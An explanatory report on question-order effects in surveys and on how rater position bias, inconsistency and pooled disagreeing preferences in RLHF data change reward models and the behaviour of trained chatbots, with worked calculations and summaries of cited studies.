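Question order can change individual answers without changing the average. Suppose a survey asks whether a chatbot should help write a speech for party L, and whether it should do so for party R. Without any order effect, 40 per cent of people would say yes to both, 20 per cent no to both, 20 per cent yes only to L and 20 per cent yes only to R. But half of the people in each of the last two groups repeat their first answer to seem fair. Equal numbers switch to yes and to no, so support for each party's speech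 stays at 60 per cent in both orders. A split-ballot test would find no difference between the orders, even though one person in five changed an answer.

This hardly affects a profile of the whole population that reports support for each speech separately, but it would distort profiles of individuals. To detect the effect, the researcher could add a third group that answers the two questions on different days. If the delay removed the pressure to be consistent, 40 per cent of that group would give different answers to the two questions, compared with 20 per cent in the other groups.

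Even a clear result shows only that order matters, not which order gives the better answer. When people answer a question before seeing the other one in the pair, the survey's title, introduction and earlier topics may already have influenced them.

### When every respondent gets a random order

Two questions can be asked in two orders, but ten can be asked in more than 3.6 million, so longer surveys often give each respondent a separate random order, and researchers test afterwards whether answers changed with position. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) did this with a 53-question survey of 11,793 Facebook users about the product and the company.

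The researchers kept only completed surveys, about 30 per cent of the total. If they had included unfinished ones, only the more patient people would have answered the later questions, and this change in who was answering would have looked like an effect of position. For each question, they fitted a straight line relating people's answers to how far through the survey the question appeared. The slope gave the expected difference in answers between asking the question last and asking it first.

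With 53 questions, some slopes will look large by chance. To find out how large, the researchers shuffled the recorded positions 200 times, which broke any real link between position and answer, and fitted the lines again each time. They considered a question's position effect credible if its actual slope fell outside the range of slopes from the shuffled data. Several questions met this criterion, and the largest difference between beginning and end was about 0.3 standard deviations.

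The researchers call these effects small, which is reasonable given their goal of shortening a survey and predicting answers to the omitted questions. But 0.3 standard deviations can be large for a value profile, since it equals 15 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. This was the largest effect among 53 questions, however, and the largest of many estimates tends to be partly due to chance.

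A straight-line fit detects gradual change over a survey, such as growing fatigue, but can miss the effect of one particular question on the next. The researchers looked for such effects separately, using a method that sets weak relationships to zero. About 10 per cent of the possible pairs showed some effect, usually less than 0.2 standard deviations, but the results depended on whether they started counting pairs at odd or even positions. They also had little data on each pair, since even if all 11,793 people had finished the survey, only about 220 would have seen any given question immediately after another given question.

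A second survey randomly assigned about 4,200 people to each of three question orders: a random one, one written by a survey expert, and one chosen by an algorithm that put the most informative questions first. Compared with the random order, the other two shifted some average answers, again by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations. The algorithm's order also lost more people at the first question and kept fewer throughout the survey, possibly because it opened with controversial questions. Three of its first four questions were among the five that people skipped most often. Question order can therefore change who answers as well as what they say, and someone who compared only the answers could mistake one effect for the other.

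None of these tests is possible if everyone answered the questions in the same order. Had Schuman and Presser asked all their respondents about birth defects first, they would have reported that 48 per cent of Americans supported a married woman's right to an abortion, and they could not have known from their data that the other order produced a majority of 61 per cent. Comparing the result with another survey that used a different order helps only a little, since the two surveys will also differ in their respondents and dates.

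### An equality that order leaves unchanged

Moore's four patterns look unrelated, but Wang and Busemeyer proposed a rule that should hold for all of them. It concerns two yes-or-no questions asked one immediately after the other:

$$p(A_{\text{yes}}, B_{\text{no}}) + p(A_{\text{no}}, B_{\text{yes}}) = p(B_{\text{yes}}, A_{\text{no}}) + p(B_{\text{no}}, A_{\text{yes}})$$

On the left, people answer A first, and on the right, they answer B first. The rule, called the QQ equality, predicts that the share of people who answer the two questions differently will be the same in both orders. In the Clinton–Gore poll, 22.1 per cent trusted one man but not the other when the Clinton question came first, and 22.5 per cent when the Gore question came first. Those shares are almost identical, even though trust in Gore was more than 9 points lower when the question about him came second.

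They derived the equality from quantum probability, which physicists use when one measurement disturbs the next. According to Inside Science, Wang does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. The model represents a person's state of belief as an arrow of length one, and each possible answer as a direction, or a set of directions, in the same space. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, on that answer. Once the person has answered, the arrow points along the answer she gave, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from this new direction.

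In a simplified example, the directions for "yes, Clinton is honest" and "yes, Gore is honest" are 45 degrees apart, and the person's arrow starts nearer to Gore's. The chance of a yes to the first question is 96 per cent if it is about Gore and 70 per cent if it is about Clinton. After either answer, the arrow lies at 45 degrees to both the yes and no directions for the other man, so the chance of a yes to the second question is 50 per cent for either man and the gap between them disappears.

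The equality itself takes only a little algebra. Let *A* and *B* stand for projection onto "yes" for each question, so that 1 − *A* and 1 − *B* are projection onto "no". When A comes first, the chance of giving the same answer twice depends on

$$ABA + (1-A)(1-B)(1-A) = 1 - A - B + AB + BA$$

The right-hand side stays the same if *A* and *B* are swapped, so the chance of matching answers is the same in both orders. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, so researchers can't tune the model to fit a result.

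Wang and Busemeyer first tested the equality on six datasets. It held within chance in five, but two of these were laboratory experiments with about 110 people per order, which could have missed a violation of up to 12 points. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) provided much stronger support, using 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. Inside Science reports that the equality held whenever the two questions came back to back and failed, as predicted, in a survey with a third question between them. However, the equality holds automatically if order has no effect on a pair of questions, so only pairs with a real order effect test the model.

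The Hall of Fame questions broke the equality by 15 points. Wang and Busemeyer say the model should fail there, because it assumes that only the previous answer changes a person's state, but respondents also heard background information between the questions. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) disputes this explanation. If the background counts as part of each question, the survey asked two longer questions back to back, and the equality should hold at least approximately. The model's supporters can explain away a failure too easily unless they can say in advance what counts as part of a question.

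A successful test also does not show that judgement follows quantum rules. Wang and Busemeyer argue that models based on ordinary probability do not generally predict the equality, but some simple ones do. In the example of the two party speeches, half of the people whose views on the two questions differed repeated their first answer, so 20 per cent gave different answers in either order. The equality still holds if the groups are unequal and averages shift. Suppose 30 per cent favour helping only L and 10 per cent only R. Support for L then falls from 70 to 60 per cent when its question comes second, and support for R rises from 50 to 60 per cent when its question does, but 20 per cent still give different answers in both orders. A wish to appear consistent can therefore satisfy the equality without quantum mathematics, although this simple model cannot produce Moore's additive or subtractive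 patterns.

Physicists and psychologists have raised related objections. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017) asks whether a classical model that also uses projections could give the same results. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) describes models that produce order effects and satisfy the equality even though the two questions are compatible in the quantum sense, which the original model does not allow. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the standard theory can't combine order effects with people's tendency to repeat their answers. In the simplified example, someone who called Clinton honest, answered about Gore and then heard the Clinton question again would have an even chance of giving the same answer, whereas most people would presumably repeat themselves.

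*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026), which supports the quantum model, calls the equality corroborated and says that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away" because they reveal how judgement works. One can accept part of this without accepting the quantum model. If people form an opinion only when asked, there may be no order-free answer for a better survey to recover. But a survey that uses one order still reports only the result of that order, and readers will take it for the respondents' general view unless the researchers publish the order and, if they tested others, how much the answers changed.

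## Do raters of AI responses give the same judgement when order or occasion changes?

A rating task has more orderings than a questionnaire. These include the order of the two AI responses, the order of the items and, if the rater gives several labels, the order of the labels. The rater may also have been working for a minute or for three hours. Any of these can change a rater's judgement of the same text, but researchers can't detect the change in most preference data because each rater judges each item only once.

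### Which response comes first

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured this position effect in people. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two candidate responses, and recruited 106 Americans on Prolific. Half read the responses and half heard them in a synthetic voice. Participants got the two responses one after the other and scored each from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect) on a slider that hid the number. The researchers balanced which response came first.

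In a study by Broukhim and colleagues, raters scored the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7). This effect did not differ significantly between readers and listeners, although the paper introduces it as a feature of audio. The paper also lists a preference for the first response among the known biases of such data. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the layout, as many interfaces show both responses at once.

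An effect of 2.6 points matters mainly in close comparisons. Readers who declared a winner had scored it a median of 34 points above the loser. But suppose two versions of a chatbot are equally good, and a rater's scores for them differ by chance with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the new version always appears second, it will win about 53 per cent of comparisons, and with enough raters that will look like a real improvement. Randomising the order removes the advantage from the average, but not from individual comparisons.

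AI models used as judges also show position effects, but these are not evidence of how people behave. In *Prism-1* (2026), for example, swapping the order of two headlines changed 22 per cent of one model's answers about which had drawn more clicks, and 30 per cent of another's.

### Earlier items, earlier labels and time on the task

Evidence on how earlier items affect later judgements comes mostly from studies of labelling social media posts. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had people label tweets as hate speech or offensive language, and found that tweets shown later were less likely to get either label. Eckman and colleagues note that the study's design could not show why. They also cite a 2017 study by Mathur and colleagues that found order effects in two standard language datasets.

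A steady decline in the labels suggests something that builds up, such as boredom, fatigue or a rising standard for what counts as hateful. Raters may also get better at the task, in which case the later labels are more accurate. Contrast with the previous tweet does not easily explain the decline. If the order is random, a tweet is as likely to follow a vicious one at position 5 as at position 50, so contrast alone would lower the labels about equally throughout.

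Some projects can't randomise the order of items. In active learning, an algorithm chooses each new item to improve the model as much as possible, and these items are often ambiguous to the model. A rater may then see a long run of borderline cases. Eckman and colleagues knew of no research that had weighed the benefit to the model against the effect of such an order on raters.

Researchers have studied label order less. In a 2023 experiment by Kern and colleagues, raters who answered about hate speech and offensive language on two separate screens applied both labels more often than raters who answered on one. According to the conference course by Eckman and colleagues, the share of tweets labelled offensive ranged from 52 to 59 per cent across five designs, and the share labelled hateful ranged from 27 to 34 per cent. The course lists label order as a possible cause of some differences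 between the designs. A clean test would keep the screens the same and change only the label order.

Broukhim and colleagues found that average scores for AI responses did not drift over 20 trials, although people who read the responses took roughly 40 per cent less time on the last trial than on the first. They attribute the speed-up to efficiency rather than declining effort. They may be right, but a stable average can't establish this, because careless raters who err equally in both directions don't change the average. The 20 trials also took readers less than half an hour, much less than a working day of labelling.

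### Having no opinion and forming one on the spot

A single rating in the same study was a poor guide to what other people thought of a response. Differences between responses accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores, and a fairly reliable average required about nine raters per response. Raters may disagree because they have different tastes, or because each would give a different score on another day. Separating these two causes requires having the same person rate the same response more than once.

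Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that AI developers have neglected the second possibility. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people who were asked the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. Many seem to have had no opinion and to have answered to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

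A constructed preference is an opinion formed on the spot. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information. Suppose a rater would choose response A over B three times out of four, depending on whether she is thinking about tone or accuracy. If she judges the pair twice, her choices will match 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Her preference for A is still real, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

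Letting people say they have no opinion may not reliably reveal non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding a "don't know" option to surveys changes the results dramatically. But in a labelling experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3 per cent of labellers given the option chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Either few of them lacked an opinion, or those who did were unwilling to say so in a paid task.

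### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two existing datasets by finding cases where one rater had scored nearly the same thing twice. The datasets were PRISM and a newer one on harm from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific scored the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm).

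Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They then measured the similarity of each pair, where 1 means identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM, because some exchanges there recur word for word, but only 0.70 in PluriHarms, because nobody there saw the same request twice. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

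| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with a gap of 15 points or more | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap across all candidate pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average to produce the overall average of 23.7. At the same 0.90 threshold, an appendix reports 43,933 pairs, 54.9 per cent of them inconsistent. That rate fits the average gap and the median rater much better, but the paper does not explain why the counts differ. The larger count may include different replies to the same message, since PRISM's participants scored up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, and a gap between those scores would show a preference rather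 than inconsistency.

The smaller count has a similar problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the responses differed, so the rater may have had a good reason to score one higher.

### The 44 identical cases

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The gaps within these pairs ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers sorted the pairs into four classes.

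| Class | Reason for the label | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing in the exchange to have a preference about | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Several defensible ways to judge the response | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Signs of misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A response that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
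| Genuine but unsettled | A real view that has not become firm | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers coded each pair on five features: the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging it conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They then assigned each pair a class by judgement rather than a fixed formula. They classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, and they present this strong link between content and class as evidence for the scheme. But they had coded an exchange as offering no basis for a preference largely because it was a greeting, so the coding itself partly produced the link.

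These 44 pairs also can't show how common any class is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because their scores differed, and say that this rules out estimating a base rate. If raters scored thousands of other identical exchanges consistently, 44 inconsistent pairs would be unremarkable. Of the 44, 26 were pleasantries or factual questions and only four involved contested values. Those four matter most for a value profile, and none was classified as a non-attitude.

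Some of the supposed non-attitudes may come from the slider. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM scores bunch at 1, 50 and 100, and 50 is the score recorded when the rater doesn't move the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of 50, among them the reply to "Hello". An unmoved slider is a measurement fault, and we can't infer from it whether the rater had an opinion.

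The scores may also have been given on the same occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, so identical responses could have appeared on the same screen. When the occasions differed, the surrounding conversation may have differed too. For example, a reply of "You're welcome" that is fine after good advice is irritating after bad advice. In an opening turn, a plain greeting may also deserve a lower score beside three warmer ones than beside three clumsy ones. Matching the prompt, response and model doesn't rule out these reasonable explanations for different scores.

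### Similar requests that were meant to differ

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected raters to find one request more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. Such differences arise because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and could keep two from the same set.

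As a result, the headline rate of 35.7 per cent counts some correct answers as inconsistent. On the four unequal pairs, about 106 of 392 judgements put the expected request more than 15 points above the other. This count uses the category definitions in the paper's appendix, because the average scores rule out those in the main text. Those 106 judgements make up 44 per cent of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. Another 31 differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction, which is better evidence of a problem.

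On the three equivalent pairs, 29 per cent of judgements differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference that depended on the wording, but the rater could equally have misread a request or entered the wrong score.

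The two reactor requests received average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. Random carelessness would not produce such a clear gap, so many raters must have responded to something in the text. One version asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Whether these differ in wording or in substance is a matter of judgement, and a single researcher decided it for all seven pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with two reworded pairs, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13 per cent) scored equivalent requests inconsistently.

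### Who gets removed when a filter removes inconsistency

The paper's most practical claim is that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms prompts. This filter does not use the pairs described so far. Three language models first sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

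$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to the scores, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

That interpretation fails if the prompts within a theme differ in severity. Suppose five requests about self-harm run from mild to severe. One rater scores them 90, 85, 95, 90 and 90, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95. The variances are 12.5 and 905. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 900, the ratios are about 0.01 and 1.0. The filter would keep the first rater, who reacted mainly to the topic, and drop the second, who ranked the requests correctly by severity. The first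 rater's average score is also 31 points higher.

In the real data, less consistent raters also saw less harm. The half of raters with lower inconsistency ratios scored requests 13.2 points more harmful than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, but the data do not show that the stricter scores are correct. Keeping only the more consistent half removes many raters who see less harm, whether they are careless or simply hold that view.

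To measure the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scores were above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6 per cent is close to the two counts combined (28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent), so it seems to include verdicts that changed when the consistent raters were left out. PluriHarms was also bound to produce many reversals, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64 per cent of its prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a few votes can decide the result.

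Some evidence suggests that the filter does not target a particular social group. Age, education, politics and other recorded traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency. But people in every group can hold a permissive view, so a filter can reduce that view's share of the ratings without changing the sample's demographics. Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of raters changes the verdicts, but not which verdicts are better. They did not test whether filtering improves a reward model, and they call that an open question.

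### Repeating items to find the cause

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains most inconsistency, because raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. But passing a check shows only that a rater was attentive at that moment. A study designed to separate the possible causes could do so better, because each should produce a different pattern. Inattentive raters should be inconsistent even on responses that obviously fail. Raters with no opinion should rate those responses consistently but be inconsistent on the subject in question, even when they read carefully. If raters form opinions on the spot, changing the wording or the previous item should move their scores in a predictable direction. If they are responding sensibly to context, restoring the original context should restore the original score.

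The basic check is to have the same rater judge an item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. Repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. For important datasets, they suggest having the same people rate 20 to 30 per cent of the items again after a week or two.

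They also advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is hard to achieve when repeating only 5 to 8 per cent of items. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so 8 per cent would be about five repeats. A rater would need nearly 190 items to reach 15 repeats at that rate. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. A rater whose true rate of agreement is 80 per cent will typically score between 70 and 90 per cent. That is enough to spot someone who is guessing, but not to rank ordinary raters. Pooling the repeats from all raters gives a much more precise estimate for the whole dataset.

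To measure a position effect this way, a developer needs to show raters some pairs again in the same order and others with the two responses swapped. If raters change their choice on 20 per cent of the unswapped pairs and 27 per cent of the swapped ones, position accounts for about 7 of those 27 points. A developer who repeated only swapped pairs might attribute all 27 to position.

Having raters repeat their judgements won't reveal whether they are consistently judging the wrong thing. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every consistency test while answering different questions. Researchers have to ask raters how they understood the word to detect this.

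## How does a biased sample change what a trained model does?

Training counts all of the raters' choices equally, even those made only because of where a response appeared on the screen. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and further training makes the AI model favour responses that score highly. Through these steps, an error of a few percentage points in the data can reverse what the model usually does.

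### From choices to scores

Developers usually base reward models on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score, *r*. The probability *p* that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Rearranging shows that the gap is the log odds of the preference:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split gives a gap of zero. If 73 per cent of raters choose A, the gap is about +1, and if 27 per cent do, it is about −1. Given enough comparisons, training sets the scores so that *p* matches the share of raters who chose A. If a biased sample makes that share wrong, the gap is wrong too.

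### From scores to behaviour

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Suppose the model can give only two answers, and gives A with probability *q*₀ before training and *q* afterwards. Training looks for the *q* that maximises

$$q\,r_A + (1-q)\,r_B - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right]$$

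The expression in square brackets measures how far the model has moved, and β is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the solution for any number of answers. Training multiplies the starting odds of an answer by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1 and the starting odds are even, the model gives each answer as often as raters preferred it. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the power is ten. The same formula applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

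The developer in the earlier example wants to know whether people would like medical answers that don't begin by telling them to see a doctor. Of all adults, 45 per cent would, but the skewed sample put the figure at 52.5 per cent. If raters comparing a direct answer with a cautious one split the same way, the gap would be +0.10 with the skewed sample instead of −0.20. The table shows how often the model would give the direct answer after training if it started from even odds.

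| Penalty strength (β) | Trained on the true share (45%) | Trained on the skewed share (52.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 88% |

With a penalty strength of 0.1, a 7.5-point error in the sample becomes a 61-point error in the model's behaviour. Most people prefer the cautious answer, but the model usually gives the direct one.

The same sampling error does little harm when opinion is lopsided. If 20 per cent of people wanted the direct answer but the figure in the sample was 27.5 per cent, the model would give that answer less than once in 10,000 answers either way. Skewed samples therefore matter most on contested questions, which are often the ones a value profile is meant to inform.

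The result also depends on the starting model. If the model initially gave the direct answer only 10 per cent of the time, training on the true share would reduce that to 1.5 per cent, and training on the skewed share would raise it to 23 per cent. The error still reverses the direction of the change, but the model would usually give the cautious answer in either case.

### When display order reverses the result

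Order can have the same effect as a skewed sample. Suppose 48 per cent of people prefer the direct answer, but the developer always shows it second, and raters slightly favour the second answer. If 53 per cent then choose it, the gap changes from −0.08 to +0.12. With even starting odds and a penalty strength of 0.1, the trained model gives the direct answer 77 per cent of the time instead of 31 per cent.

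Randomising the order removes this error. Half the raters see the direct answer second, and 53 per cent of them choose it. The other half see it first, and if being second helps the cautious answer by the same amount, 43 per cent of them choose the direct answer. The average is 48 per cent, so the gap returns to −0.08.

Even when the order is random, chance can still produce the wrong sign. With 1,000 comparisons, a true share of 48 per cent will come out above 50 per cent about one time in ten. More comparisons make this less likely, but they can't remove the bias caused by a fixed order.

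A fixed order biases the reward model only if position is correlated with some feature of the responses. If a developer always puts a new model's response second and raters tend to favor the second response, the reward model may learn to reward whatever distinguishes the new responses, such as their length. If the developer randomizes the order of each pair, the raters' position bias mostly adds noise.

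### What the calculation leaves out

These worked cases assume that the model has only two answers, that there is enough data to measure the raters' shares exactly, and that training reaches the best possible *q*. In practice, developers often stop training early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. They also collect only one or a few judgements on most prompts, so the reward model has to generalise from similar prompts. The figures of 12 and 73 per cent show how large the effect could be, but they are not a forecast for any real chatbot.

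The calculation also assumes that one score per answer can describe everyone's choices. That is wrong whenever groups of raters want different things.

### Pooling people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. This includes who the rater is, which criterion she applied, and the day of the week if her preferences vary with it. By this definition, the hour and the previous item in a task are hidden context too. The paper's analysis doesn't cover display order, because it assumes that the order of the two responses makes no difference.

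A reward model trained on unlimited data, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up, provably ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives. With only two responses, the one most raters prefer ranks higher, even if they prefer it only slightly and the minority strongly prefers the other.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit each because the information is a minor nuisance, while the other 20 per cent gain 10 units each. Showing the information would benefit customers by an average of 1.2 units, but only 20 per cent of raters vote for it. At a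 penalty strength of 0.1, a model that began with even odds of mentioning the grant would end up mentioning it about once in a million answers.

That result assumes that raters always choose what suits them. If their choices are noisy, stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the high-income students would choose the grant information 27 per cent of the time and the low-income students almost always. The grant information's overall share of choices would rise to 42 per cent, and the trained model would mention the grant in about 3 per cent of answers, still far less often than the average gain would justify.

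The company in the example may also have too few low-income customers compared with all college applicants, and recruiting more of them would correct that. But even a representative sample would lose most of the information about how much each person cares, because a comparison records only which response she preferred.

With three or more responses, pooling people's comparisons can favour one that few people strongly want. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equal groups judging summaries. The first group scores long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second scores short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third scores medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But when a medium summary is compared with either alternative, two of the three groups mildly prefer it, so it narrowly wins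 with 50.3 per cent of the choices.

The ranking can even depend on which responses the developer shows. In another of their examples, two groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising a third answer's share of the responses from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two, even though the raters and their opinions stay the same. So a project that recruits the right people can still get a different model by changing which responses it shows them.

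To see whether such reversals occur outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how political groups would score each answer option and used those scores to calculate pairwise comparisons. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20 per cent) and the top option in 136. Half of the time, shifting less than 23 per cent of the appearances between options was enough. However, people did not make these comparisons themselves, and choosing a survey answer may not express the same kind of preference as choosing a chatbot's response.

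Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. A rater who most wants A to win but fears that B will can lower B's average by ranking it below C, even if she prefers B to C. Few paid raters know enough about the training method to do this, but organised participants in a public consultation might.

### What information about raters can recover

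If half of the raters choose response A over response B, all the raters may be indifferent, or half may want A badly while the rest mildly prefer B. The anonymous choices could look the same in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method using only anonymous data can reliably rank responses by their average score across groups.

A developer who knows each rater's group can calculate the average of the groups' score gaps. In the example of medical answers, 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B prefer the direct one. If one person from each group judges every comparison, both choose the direct answer 18 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.3) and both choose the cautious one 28 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.7). The ratio of 18 to 28, about 0.64, is the product of the two groups' odds, so its logarithm, −0.44, is the sum of their score gaps. Half of that, −0.22, is the average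 gap. The original sample took three-quarters of its respondents from group A, but this doesn't affect the result because each group now contributes one choice to every comparison.

This method uses only comparisons on which the groups agree, so here it would discard 54 per cent of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method of this direct kind that reaches the right answer must discard disagreements. They suggest a more practical alternative: train a reward model for each group, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the data. For this, the developer needs enough data from every group and must know which groups matter.

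Even linking two judgements by the same anonymous person gives some information about how much opinions vary, which allows a partial correction. Community Alignment's rater identifiers would make this linking possible.

In their test on a language model, Shirali and colleagues used real chatbot responses and three types of simulated rater, which preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B matched the average preference in 93.9 per cent of test cases when trained on labels on which all types agreed, and in 89.6 per cent when the researchers ignored the types. For DPO, the figures were 71.7 and 67.4 per cent. Real groups are rarely this distinct, so the gain could be smaller for them.

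A developer who knows nothing about the raters can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. Some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model detected the conflict between the two goals even though the data didn't label which was which. Marking down responses with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

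### Training experiments with real raters

The hate speech experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of whether the design of a labelling task affects the resulting model. The researchers concluded that data collection methods affected both the labels and the performance and predictions of models trained on them, an effect they call annotation sensitivity. The share of offensive labels differed by up to seven percentage points across the five designs, so a model that reproduced those shares would flag up to seven more tweets in every hundred under one design than under another. But a tweet classifier is a much simpler system than a chatbot.

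The most direct later test on chatbots, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), varied both the raters and the design. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person scored five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. About 54 per cent of participants described themselves as liberal or rather liberal, and 19 per cent as conservative or rather conservative.

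Men found the responses less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. The paper's summary gives these differences as 18, 27.9 and 44 per cent respectively, which makes them sound larger than they are. Its appendix shows that such figures are changes in odds, calculated after the researchers reduced the five-point scale to three points. The appendix also gives 27.1 per cent for conservatives on emotional awareness, and 27.9 is its figure for sensitivity. If 40 per cent of women called a response toxic, an 18 per cent reduction in the odds would mean that about 35 per cent of men did.

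Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and to classify each response as emotionally aware or not.

| Raters compared | What was measured? | Difference between the trained models |
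|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

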